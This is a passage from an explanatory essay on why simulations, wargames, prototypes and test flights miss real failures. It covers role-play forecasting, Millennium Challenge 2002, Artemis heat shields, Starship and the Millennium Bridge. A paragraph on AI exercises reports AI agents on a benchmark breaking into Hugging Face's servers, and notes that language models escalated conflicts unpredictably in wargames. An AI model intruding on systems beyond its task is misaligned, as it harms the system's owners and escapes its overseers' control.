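A little over half of the predicted gain remained in the detailed model. Simplification does not explain all of the difference, because the two models also used different magnesium alloys. The researchers did not test the design with the 32% gain in the detailed model.

Both optimizers sometimes responded to faults in the simplified model. Tosca reduced its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, by 39%, but strain built up in places outside that target. In one spot it reached 2.7 times the highest strain in the material data. The model assumed that stress stays constant beyond the data, so Tosca's target did not reflect the excess strain.

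The agent's behaviour depended partly on the information in its prompt. The simulation held the stent in place at three points, which artificially loaded the bends nearby. When the researchers removed everything from the prompt that identified the part as a stent, the agent moved a link away from one of these supports, which avoided the artificial load without improving the design. With the full description, it proposed a sensible change to the struts. This comparison rests on single attempts. The agent's knowledge of the physics did not stop it from relying on false results, though. When the researchers shuffled the strain figures between bends, 14 of the 18 bends that the agent expected to be most strained were among those that the false figures indicated.

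A second model gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality only if its errors are unrelated to the first model's and engineers don't use it to choose the winner. If they run a hundred finalists through the second, more detailed model and keep the best one, they bring back the optimizer's curse, though with smaller errors if that model is better. If both models leave out the same effect, as Boeing's theory and fatigue test on the 737 left out salt air, the second will repeat the first one's error.

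## Wargames and tabletop exercises

Some plans depend mainly on what other people decide to do. A naval campaign, a pay offer or a pandemic response can fail because an opponent, a union or a ministry does something unexpected. Such choices are hard to simulate, so planners ask other people to play the parts. An opponent in a wargame looks for a plan's weak points because exploiting them helps them win, much as an optimizer finds a simulator's weak points because they raise its score.

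### Roles, rules and umpires

In a wargame, each side's moves change the situation that the others face. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame SITREP 230322 N5/N7 Plans/Design* (2023) quotes a definition by Goldblum and Reddie in which players "must live with the consequences" of their decisions. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario, and a facilitator usually introduces the next event from a script, regardless of what they have decided. A tabletop exercise is cheaper and is often enough to reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, but no participant is trying to exploit that confusion.

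A typical military game has a Blue team for the sponsor's side, a Red team for the opponent, and umpires. Each team reads a briefing on its goals and forces and then submits a move. The umpires decide what the moves achieve, tell each team what it would be able to see, and start the next turn.

People have argued for two centuries about how much freedom umpires should have. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports that umpires of the early Kriegsspiel in the 1820s used tables and dice to decide what a cannon did to a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Current handbooks call the first method rigid and the second free. Under a semi-rigid method, the rules give a result and the lead umpire may overrule it.

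After the game, the players and umpires discuss what happened and why. In a survey that Epstein co-wrote, 16 specialists in crisis exercises agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and debriefing were important, but did not consider realism essential. Stephen Downes-Martin, who has chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, thinks the players' reasons are more worth keeping than their decisions. Planners can check those reasons against other evidence, while the decisions show only what one group did on one occasion.

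### Role-play against expert forecasts

The closest thing to a controlled test of such methods comes from two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. They took real disputes with known outcomes, disguised most of them, and compared several ways of predicting what the parties would decide.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used role-playing to forecast the decisions made in conflicts. For a nurses' pay dispute, five students played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each read a description of their role, then one of the dispute, and put on a name badge. The two sides negotiated, usually for 45 minutes to an hour, and had to accept the mediator's help if they had not agreed within 30 minutes. The group then picked the decision closest to its own from a list, and Green counted this as its forecast. Other students read the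 same material and chose from the same list without role-playing, as did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined the results for eight disputes. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Dispute | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
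|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demanding government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
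| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players were mostly students, and the game theorists had a median of six years' experience. When Green took the most common forecast for each dispute, the role-play forecasts were correct for seven of the eight disputes and the game theorists' forecasts for three. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people how accurate they expected each method to be, and the median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

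People seem to forecast decisions in a conflict more accurately when they act it out than when they think about the other side's position. In Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students thought through each party's role before forecasting decisions in nine conflicts. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, hardly better than chance at 28%. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. This is good evidence for rehearsing a negotiation as well as reviewing the plan for it, since a reviewer who imagines the opponent's reply is also thinking through a role rather than acting it out.

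Eight disputes is a small sample. If the two methods were equally good, role-play would beat the game theorists in all eight only once in 256 times, but Green accepts that nobody can show these disputes to be representative. There is also no evidence that the game theorists built formal models. They typically spent well under an hour on each dispute, so role-play was compared with their quick judgement, and a proper analysis might do better. According to Advat's *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), the economist Gary Bolton also argued that designing a good role-play itself takes knowledge of game theory.

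The researchers also had a stake in the result. Reviewers complained that the experimenters expected role-play to win and that their procedures varied. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) replied that the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists, and that varied procedures guard against bias. But he had gathered much of the earlier data and, with the journal editor's permission, had told Green that his paper would be accepted if it dealt reasonably with reviewers' objections.

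Armstrong's analysis also dropped a sixth dispute from the 2002 study, about a drug company's board, in which game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Armstrong excluded it because the drug's consumers took no part in the role-play, so the two sides never interacted. That reason is sensible, but it came after the results, and dropping the dispute lowered the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%.

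The list of options is a bigger limitation for anyone looking for failures that appear only in execution. For six of the eight disputes, the list was written after the dispute had ended, so it always included the actual outcome. Planners in a live dispute have no such list, and the outcome that ruins their plan may be one that nobody would have written down.

### The US Navy's games against Japan

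Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played more than 300 wargames, many against "Orange", which stood for Japan. They moved model ships across a floor and calculated the effects of gunfire from tables. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that only the kamikaze attacks near the end of the war had surprised the Navy.

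The games probably helped. Players repeatedly found it hard to rush a fleet across the Pacific to save the Philippines, and the Navy's planners moved towards a slower advance that captured bases on the way. Nimitz's praise was too generous, though. In the night battles of 1942, Japanese torpedoes hit American ships from distances that American officers had thought impossible, and the games in Newport could not have included a weapon the Navy didn't know about. Nor would more games have revealed that the Navy's own Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet too deep. The Navy found that out in 1942 by firing a few torpedoes through a fishing net.

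Errors in wargames are common. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, examined declassified games from the British War Office's rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine and found significant errors, but still regards games as invaluable. A game's tables are a model, so they need validation against measurements as much as a computer simulation does. Players explore choices, and what they discover is only as reliable as the rules that turn those choices into results.

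### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002, the US military's most disputed wargame, was meant to assess U.S. Joint Forces Command's new ideas for fighting quickly with better information. Congress had required the experiment, which cost $250 million. It ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, according to the Pentagon briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations and a mixture of live and simulated forces.

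Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red team. Expecting an attack, he struck first at a fleet of 16 ships. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger instead of by radio so that Blue could not intercept them. Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024), which published a partly declassified report on the game.

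The organizers put the ships back in play and continued. Van Riper said they ordered Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radars where Blue could destroy them, to reveal the position of some units, and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. He called the game "rigged". Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* points out that the command's own review acknowledged constraining Red's freedom to ensure a Blue victory.

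The organizers restarted the game partly because thousands of live troops were waiting to practise a landing. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that reviving a force killed on the first day gave 13 more days of experiment, which is a good reason to restart a game. The later days could still test whether headquarters staff were able to use the new procedures, but not whether the procedures would defeat an opponent who was free to respond, because the organizers had ruled out the responses that might have beaten those procedures.

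Red's success is also limited evidence, because it was one attack and computer models determined how many missiles got through. Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), describes its evaluations as subjective and says that Red's staff could watch Blue apply the new concepts but could not observe the effects of technical or procedural changes. The attack gave the Navy a reason to test its defences against swarms of small boats, even if its real odds were much better than the game suggested.

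Joint Forces Command developed the ideas, ran the test and wrote the report. A sponsor in that position can bias a game without falsifying anything, because it chooses the scenario, the rules and when to stop. Any unwelcome result can also look like a fault in the game.

Sponsors can also ignore a result. In 1999 the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival generators. The executives' behaviour in these roles differed so much from how they thought a market should work that the company disregarded the forecast. One of its managers told Green that the role-play had "foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

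### A pandemic exercise and a pandemic

In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, in which more than 900 people from ministries, hospitals and local services spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic. The exercise's report concluded that Britain was not ready for a severe pandemic and warned that social care would struggle with the demand. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged patients into care homes to free beds for people with Covid-19, and the homes suffered some of the worst losses. By then the government had carried out fewer than half of the exercise's recommendations.

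The exercise was less useful for learning how to stop a disease from spreading. Its scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when influenza was already widespread, so nobody had to decide whether to trace contacts, close borders or order people to stay at home, which were the first decisions to be made in 2020. Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had discussed quarantine and contact tracing in a smaller exercise earlier in 2016, about the coronavirus that causes MERS, but it had little influence on the country's plans.

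### Why a game gives no probability

Cygnus exposed a weakness in social care without showing how likely a pandemic was. The chance that a plan fails in a particular way is

P(failure) = P(situation) × P(failure, given the situation),

if the failure can happen only in that situation. The designers of a game choose the situation, usually because it is difficult, so the game contains no information about the first factor.

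A game can provide some evidence about the second factor, but each run is only one observation. Even if six out of ten role-plays end in a strike, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 26% to 88%. More runs would narrow the interval, but they would still only estimate how often these players, with this briefing, go on strike. Real negotiators, unlike the players, have careers and money at stake. A review of work on wargaming published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, similarly argues that games may be more realistic than surveys but not realistic enough to support claims about real decisions.

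Armstrong describes a case where the role-play frequencies were still useful. Before a negotiation over a journal's royalties, the chance of a cancelled contract was estimated at 12% by unaided judgement, but 42% of role-plays ended in cancellation. The parties did cancel the contract. One event can't show that 42% was the right figure, but that figure was high enough to justify precautions.

Many wargamers say that games don't predict at all. Rubel (2019), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, reports this as the accepted view but notes that most games concern the future, so their predictive value matters. Green's results suggest that this view is too pessimistic for small disputes with known parties and a short list of outcomes, but they provide little support for using games to predict a war.

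### Exercises about AI, and AI in the exercises

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Exercises like these can reveal that two governments would misread each other's moves. But researchers can't compare the players with people in a past event of the same kind, as Green could for nurses and footballers.

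A 2026 exercise from the Long Game Project, Epstein's organisation, started from a real event in July that year, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The exercise covers the following six months and has seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents. Participants consider what people could prove about the agents' intentions under three standards of evidence.

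Epstein used nine scripted runs of this exercise to measure the umpire's influence. In each of 378 actions, a player stated the odds of success, an umpire set a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls the same and changed only the umpire. About 14% to 16% of outcomes changed when a language model set the target freely and then judged the same actions again, compared with 3% to 6% when it adjusted a target from the rulebook.

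A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8, and a check of the overall success rate would have missed most of the changes. One of the exercise's four published findings rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time a model judged the actions again. Epstein did not measure which rulings were right, and the scripted players couldn't react to them. In a live game, one changed ruling could alter every later move. Downes-Martin therefore calls the umpire the dominant player and wants analysts to study umpires' behaviour as closely as players'.

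Language models can also act as players. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries, and all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found broad agreement but clear differences in particular choices. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

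Researchers can easily run a game a thousand times with models as the players, which gives a precise estimate of how often those models would make a given choice. To find out whether people would make the same choice, researchers could repeat Green's comparison with models in the roles. They would need disputes that ended after the models were trained, because a model may have read how older ones turned out. For the same reason, Green excluded anyone who correctly identified a dispute.

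## Prototypes and test flights

Engineers have to build and run a machine to find out whether it works, and they usually start with its parts. A component test exposes one part, or a sample of material, to a particular stress such as heat, and is cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times. An integrated ground test runs the assembled machine, or a large piece of it, to show whether the parts work together. In a static fire, for example, a crew clamps a rocket stage to a stand and runs its engines. A test flight exposes the machine to its real environment, where all the stresses act at once and in the order they would in use.

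NASA's Artemis I mission showed how much a flight can add. In late 2022 the agency sent its Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew, on the first flight of its Space Launch System rocket. The mission met its main objectives, but it also revealed problems that years of ground tests had not. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) describes several of them:

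- Circuit breakers in Orion's power system opened 24 times without a command. Ground tests had led NASA to expect none. Investigators blamed radiation.
- Three of the four bolts that had joined the capsule to the rest of the spacecraft melted and eroded more than expected.
- The launch tower needed more than $26 million of repairs, about five times the budget. Acoustic tests had concentrated on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20, but vibrations of 6 to 8 hertz opened the electrical cabinets and let in corrosive exhaust.
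- The launch also blew off the tower's lift doors. People had called them blast doors, but they were fibreglass doors designed to keep out the wind.

Some of these problems could have been found without a flight. The thermal model used to make the prediction for the bolts had an error, and the corrected model predicts more melting than Orion's design can tolerate. A reviewer could also have asked what the lift doors were made of.

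### Why a thousand tests missed the heat shield problem

Orion's heat shield caused the most concern. It covers the blunt end of the capsule with Avcoat, a material from the Apollo programme that carries heat away from the spacecraft as it chars and erodes. It should erode smoothly, but on Artemis I, charred pieces broke off at 103 places, leaving some holes more than an inch deep. The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, so a crew would have been safe, but the Inspector General warned that a repeat could lead to the loss of the capsule or its crew. Flying debris could also have disabled a parachute.

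The evidence before the flight had looked strong. Engineers had tested Orion's thermal protection materials more than 1,000 times in arc jets, which blow extremely hot, fast gas over a sample. NASA's *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests, Orion's Heat Shield Ready*, published during the mission, quotes Jeremy Vander Kam, one of the system's managers, as saying that "everything points to" a shield that would work well.

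An Orion capsule had also flown in 2014, but with a different heat shield. Workers had filled its roughly 300,000 honeycomb cells with Avcoat one by one, according to the Space.com columnist Leonard David. To save time and money, the manufacturer later switched to fewer than 200 pre-shaped blocks. The 2014 capsule also re-entered the atmosphere at 9 kilometres per second, Bose and Santos report in *Post-Flight Assessment of Avcoat Thermal Protection System for the Exploration Flight Test-1*. A capsule returning from the Moon travels at about 11 kilometres per second, so each kilogram has roughly 50% more energy to lose. Artemis I was therefore the first flight of the block design and Orion's first return at lunar speed.

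It was also the first use of Orion's skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises out of it and then makes its final descent. Engineers had tried to reproduce the skip on the ground, but NASA found that their tests used much higher heating rates than the capsule experienced in flight. Strong heating quickly turns the outer Avcoat into a porous char, which lets the gas that forms inside escape. The gentler heating in flight still produced gas but formed char more slowly, so the gas was trapped and pressure built up until the material cracked.

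The harsher test was therefore easier to pass. Engineers often test a part under heavier loads than it will meet and assume it will then survive lighter ones, but this was false for Avcoat.

The former astronaut and heat shield researcher Charles Camarda (2026) says in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that an arc jet test in 2019 had already caused cracking and loss of material, and that the programme's engineers dismissed the result. He found it in an independent review that NASA has released only with heavy redactions. If he is right, the engineers overlooked a failure that their own test had exposed, as Basili and Selby's software testers often did.

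### Finding the cause

Engineers cut about 200 samples from the recovered shield and found that some areas, about 6% of the surface, had been permeable (porous enough to let gas through) from the start. These areas had neither cracked nor lost char, although they had been through the same flight as the rest of the shield. This comparison was the best clue that trapped gas had caused the damage elsewhere.

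Engineers then tried to produce the cracks on purpose. They ran 121 tests in eight campaigns, using arc jets, a laser facility that could X-ray the material as it heated, and a machine that applied two kinds of heating to full-size blocks. After improving the arc jets, they could reproduce the heating that sensors had measured on Artemis I, and the Avcoat cracked. In one test, they heated a block that was permeable in only one half, which helped confirm the diagnosis. An independent review team agreed with it.

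The laboratory tests are good evidence for the cause, because the same explanation accounts for the pattern on the flown shield and the cracks in the laboratory samples. They are weaker evidence about how a whole shield will behave. Camarda objected that small, flat samples do not experience the vibration, bending and air pressure that act on a curved structure 16.5 feet across.

### The decision to fly a crew

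The next mission, Artemis II, would carry four astronauts, and its heat shield was already on the capsule before Artemis I flew. The shield had no permeable areas. According to *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026), NASA had changed the design to make the bonds between the shield and the capsule easier to test. NASA's diagnosis of the cracking on Artemis I implied that this change made the new shield more prone to cracking than the earlier one.

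Replacing the heat shield would have added a long delay, so NASA changed the trajectory. Orion would come in more steeply and rise only slightly between its two periods of heating, which would leave less time for gas to build up. An Ars Technica article reprinted by *Raumfahrt* (2026) reports that this cut the distance Orion could fly after re-entry from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, leaving fewer ways to avoid bad weather at the landing site. The Inspector General had also warned that a new trajectory could introduce new failures, and NASA would not test it on an uncrewed flight first.

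Camarda opposed the flight, as did Dan Rasky, a heat shield specialist who had spent more than 30 years at NASA. They did not dispute that trapped gas had cracked the shield. In Wattles (2026), *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*, Camarda argues that NASA's computer model could indicate when cracks would start but not how they would grow, which is what determines whether large pieces break off. He also had an objection to the new trajectory. NASA data showed that 40–45% of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first period of heating, before the skip, so he expected the change to do little good. (NASA did not show him the new trajectory at the meeting where he raised his concerns.)

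Danny Olivas, another former astronaut and a member of the independent review team, agreed that the model could not predict crack growth. But it had correctly reproduced the conditions that led to cracking on Artemis I, and its predictions matched laboratory tests. He also relied on a worst-case analysis in which a whole block of Avcoat came off. NASA calculated that the carbon-fibre structure underneath would still protect the crew. This argument was useful because it did not depend on predicting the cracks. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation and also supported the flight, still called the risk moderate, not low.

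### What the second flight showed

Artemis II returned safely on 10 April 2026. Early inspections found much less char loss on the heat shield than after Artemis I, and NASA (2026) reported that the shield's performance was consistent with the arc jet tests it had run after that earlier flight. In October, NASA confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports char loss in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and says that work on samples and scans was continuing.

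The result strongly supports NASA's view that the trajectory mattered, particularly since the new shield was less permeable than the old one. It counts against Camarda's prediction. If the change had prevented only the losses that came after the first period of heating, and his percentages applied to all 103 places, more than 40 losses would have remained.

However, the flight is much weaker evidence that the decision was safe. Even with a one-in-twenty chance of the shield killing the crew, they would have come home 95% of the time, so a reckless decision could also have led to a safe return. The flight also does not fully establish that the shields for later missions will be safe, since NASA is changing the material again, to a more permeable Avcoat.

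### Starship and the deliberate use of failure

SpaceX develops its Starship rocket by flying uncrewed prototypes early and expecting to lose some of them. Starship had flown 12 times without a crew by the end of May 2026, whereas NASA put people aboard the second flight of its own rocket. Eight of the Starship flights had led to mishap investigations overseen by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A launch that does not go as planned can count as a mishap even if nothing explodes.

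Starship's seventh flight, in January 2025, showed the limits of ground tests. According to *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'* (Wall, 2025), SpaceX concluded that the upper stage had probably vibrated several times more strongly than in testing. The vibration strained the propulsion system, fuel and oxygen leaked into a space above the engines faster than the vents could remove them, and fires shut down all but one engine. The stage then destroyed itself automatically. A static fire can miss such problems because a rocket clamped to a stand does not shake as it would in flight.

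SpaceX ran a 60-second static fire with the next ship and used the results to change the fuel lines, propellant temperatures and thrust. It also added vents and a system to flush the space with nitrogen. But Flights 8 and 9 also ended in mishap investigations.

The company's longer-term remedy was a new engine, Raptor 3, which would eliminate most of the joints that could leak. But the engine had never flown before Flight 12, on 22 May 2026. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reports that one of the booster's 33 engines failed during the ascent and several did not restart after the stages separated. The booster hit the Gulf of Mexico hard. The upper stage also lost an engine but reached its planned splashdown site in the Indian Ocean.

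### What repeated flights buy, and who pays

The arithmetic of clean test runs also applies to flights. A fault that appears on one flight in ten has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in twelve flights, but a fault that appears on one flight in a hundred has only an 11% chance. Flying often is therefore a much better way to find common faults than rare ones. Starship's twelve flights also used three versions of the rocket, so no single design flew twelve times.

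Risking the loss of a prototype makes sense when nobody is aboard and the next one can still be changed. SpaceX already had the hardware for Flight 13 in production when Flight 12 flew. NASA expected to have spent more than $55 billion on its rocket, capsule and ground systems by September 2025, so it could hardly treat a capsule as expendable. More than three years passed between the rocket's two flights, yet Artemis I came too late to affect the design of the next heat shield. NASA could still use what it learned from the flight, but only because the trajectory was easier to change than the shield.

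SpaceX pays for its lost rockets, but its test flights also put people under the flight path at risk without their consent. Debris from Flight 7 fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands. Ground tests carry risks too, and a Starship exploded on its test stand in June 2025. The FAA had no reports of public injury or damage to public property from Flight 12. But even twelve flights without an injury would be consistent with a chance of injury as high as 22% per flight, at 95% confidence. A regulator therefore has to rely on calculations of where debris could fall, rather than wait for the flight record to show that the public is safe.

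### Iterative testing in companies and defence programmes

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has recommended that weapons programmes move closer to SpaceX's approach, though it did not recommend accepting the loss of rockets. In 2023 it reported that leading companies develop products through repeated cycles of design, testing and production. They first aim for a minimum viable product, the simplest version that customers would find useful, and then improve it using customer feedback. They use digital twins to test changes before building them.

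GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's testing policies with these practices. The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of them, but the policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The expected time to deliver a first usable capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes, compared with 10 years across 82 programmes in 2019. GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier, and the Pentagon fully accepted seven.

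Part of the problem is that some tests happen late. The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, which gives designers feedback, from operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic conditions. Programmes have traditionally done the first round of operational testing on units from an early production run. A fault is expensive to correct by then, as it was with the Artemis II heat shield.

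But interviews with successful firms can't prove that iterative testing made them successful. If nine out of ten successful firms work in short cycles, and so do nine out of ten that failed, the practice doesn't explain the difference, and a study of successful firms alone can't detect this. Successful firms may also have better engineers, or products that are easier to build and discard than a submarine. The long delays in defence don't prove the case either, because GAO itself says that tests often expose problems that began with unrealistic plans. The stronger argument for testing early is that a design is cheaper to change before production starts.

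### How prototypes mislead

A prototype can work well and still be a poor guide to the final product. Skilled workers often build the prototype by hand and correct small defects as they go, while a factory makes the final product differently. The hand-filled heat shield on Orion's 2014 test flight had defects, including cracks in its seams, and NASA considered it only marginally acceptable for that flight. The blocks that replaced it were easier to make but failed in another way. A small prototype may also not reveal problems that arise only at full size.

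Expert operators can hide a fault by working around it. When Orion's circuit breakers opened on Artemis I, flight controllers commanded them closed again, and the mission continued. For Artemis II, NASA changed the software and planned to train the crew and controllers to respond, but it had no permanent hardware fix. Ordinary users won't have specialists to work around a product's faults, which is a good reason to let some of them try a prototype before the design is final.

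Prototypes may also lack the parts that will cause trouble. Artemis I did not fully test Orion's life support system, because some of the equipment was missing and no crew was aboard to breathe the air.

Gentle test conditions are the most familiar cause of a misleading pass, as in the slower re-entry of 2014. Making a test harsher does not reliably fix this, as the arc jet tests showed. Engineers need to know the real conditions, and sometimes they can learn them only by flying. NASA's most informative tests of Avcoat came after Artemis I, when sensors in the shield had recorded the heating that engineers needed to reproduce in the arc jets.

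## Failures that appear only at full scale or full load

A design that works at a small size or under a light load can fail at full size or under full load. Sometimes the cause is geometry. If engineers double every dimension of a tower, it weighs eight times as much, but the cross-section that carries the weight is only four times as large, so the stress on the material doubles. They can calculate this in advance because the stress rises smoothly with size.

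Thresholds are harder to anticipate, because a system may show no sign of trouble until the load crosses one. They often come from feedback, in which a disturbance strengthens its own cause. Parts that share something, such as a floor, a fuel line or a budget, can also affect one another in ways that testing a single part would not reveal. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts, from 6 pairs among 4 parts to 120 pairs among 16.

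### London's Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames with unusually flat suspension cables, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When it was crowded, it swayed sideways by up to about 70 millimetres, and some people had to hold on to the railings. The swaying died down whenever the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The bridge closed two days after it opened.

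The London Millennium Bridge's vertical movements matched predictions, but the designers had not foreseen how walkers would affect a deck that moves sideways. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, explains that a few people had described the effect but nobody had measured the force walkers exert. Most bridge engineers did not know about earlier cases, such as the Auckland Harbour Bridge, which demonstrators had made sway in 1975.

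Arup therefore put crowds on the closed bridge, starting with 100 people in July 2000. In a test on the north span, the organizers gradually added walkers. The span moved very little at first, but the sway grew rapidly once the crowd passed a critical size, which *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) gives as about 165 people. The organizers stopped the test for safety.

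Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, reported that the force from the walkers depends on the bridge's own movement. On average, each walker pushes the deck in the direction it is already going, with a force of

F = kv,

where *v* is the deck's sideways speed and *k* is about 300 newtons for each metre per second. Every bridge also has some damping, meaning friction and similar effects that resist movement, and this force is proportional to speed too. Each walker therefore cancels a small part of the damping. When the crowd is large enough to cancel all of it, any slight sway will grow. For a span that sways most in the middle and not at all at its ends, Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give a formula that works out to a critical number of

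N = 8πcfM / k.

Here *f* is the number of sways per second and *M* is roughly the mass that moves. The damping *c* is expressed as a fraction of "critical damping", the least damping that would stop the bridge from swinging back and forth.

Below the critical number of people, a sway dies out, though more slowly than on an empty bridge. Years of light use are therefore no evidence that a bridge can take a large crowd. Even above the critical number, a bridge can pass a test by luck. Low and Burnton report that the sway did not always start immediately and may need a trigger such as wind.

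The formula is only as accurate as its damping value, which engineers seldom know well before a bridge is built. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) and *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) model the bridge with the same mass, but their damping values differ by a factor of 2.7. With these values, the formula gives critical numbers of about 73 and 195, compared with about 165 in the test.

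Arup considered making the bridge stiffer, so that it would sway too fast for walkers to drive it. This would have meant raising the centre span's frequency about threefold, which required more than nine times the stiffness. The engineers added damping instead, mostly with 37 devices that work like a car's shock absorbers. They designed for two people per square metre, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 on the opening day. Above about 1.8, people are packed too tightly to walk normally, so they push the bridge less. The design therefore covers the worst crowd physically possible. The engineers first tried a few prototype dampers on the bridge, and these performed as calculated. The Hindu reported that 2,000 volunteers walked on the bridge before it reopened in February 2002.

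The explanation has changed since then. Arup's engineers thought that people fell into step with the sway and so strengthened it, and Strogatz and colleagues modeled this much as others had modeled fireflies that flash in unison. Belykh and colleagues argue that the sway causes people to walk in step, rather than the reverse. People on a moving deck place their feet to keep their balance, and on average this feeds energy into the sway even if no two are in step. In their simulations, large movements began when the total damping fell below zero, before the crowd synchronized. They also reviewed reports from about 30 bridges and found little evidence of people walking in step. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways movements at once, neither of which matched the average walking rhythm.

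Arup's formula does not depend on this dispute, because it uses the measured force, whatever causes it. But a designer who believed that walkers must fall into step might consider a bridge safe if it sways at a different rhythm from walking. Belykh and colleagues call that approach potentially dangerous.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

The sway of the Millennium Bridge died away if the crowd stopped walking, but some computer systems stay overloaded after the original problem has gone. Bronson and colleagues drew on failures at Facebook to set out a framework for these metastable failures in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021).

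*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a simple example. A system can answer 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief fault delays its answers, so the programs that sent the requests time out and resend them. The system now receives 560 requests a second, 280 new ones and 280 retries. It spends much of its time on requests that have already timed out, so its answers keep arriving too late and causing more retries, and the load stays at 560 after the fault ends.

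Suppose a system can handle 300 requests a second and easily handles its normal load of 280. If a fault then causes every request to be retried once, the load doubles to 560, and the system can recover only when new requests fall below 150 a second. Any normal load between 150 and 300 leaves it vulnerable to this failure. At 140, the retries would raise the load to only 280, and the backlog would clear.

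A load test at a steady 280 requests a second could run for a week without revealing that a system can't recover from overload. Testers have to overload the system, return to the normal load and see whether it recovers. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports such a test on software that runs a large language model. After the burst, requests arrived at only 60% of capacity, but the system did not recover during the 720 seconds of observation because retries kept refilling its queue.

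*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) reports 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, found by searching public incident reports. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so the search can't show how common such failures are. Retries sustained more than half of the 22, but other feedback loops can have the same effect. Slack's outage in February 2022 involved a cache, a store of recent answers that spares the main database from repeated work. As the cache emptied, more requests went to the database, which became too overloaded to refill it.

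Amazon Web Services had a similar failure in October 2025. A fault in the system that directs traffic to its DynamoDB database made the database unreachable, and the effects spread to 141 of the company's services. Engineers restored access in under three hours, but the system that manages the physical servers behind Amazon's rented computers did not recover with it. It had to reconnect to a huge number of servers at once, which took so long that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They cleared the queue about three hours after the database came back, by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

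### The N1 Moon rocket

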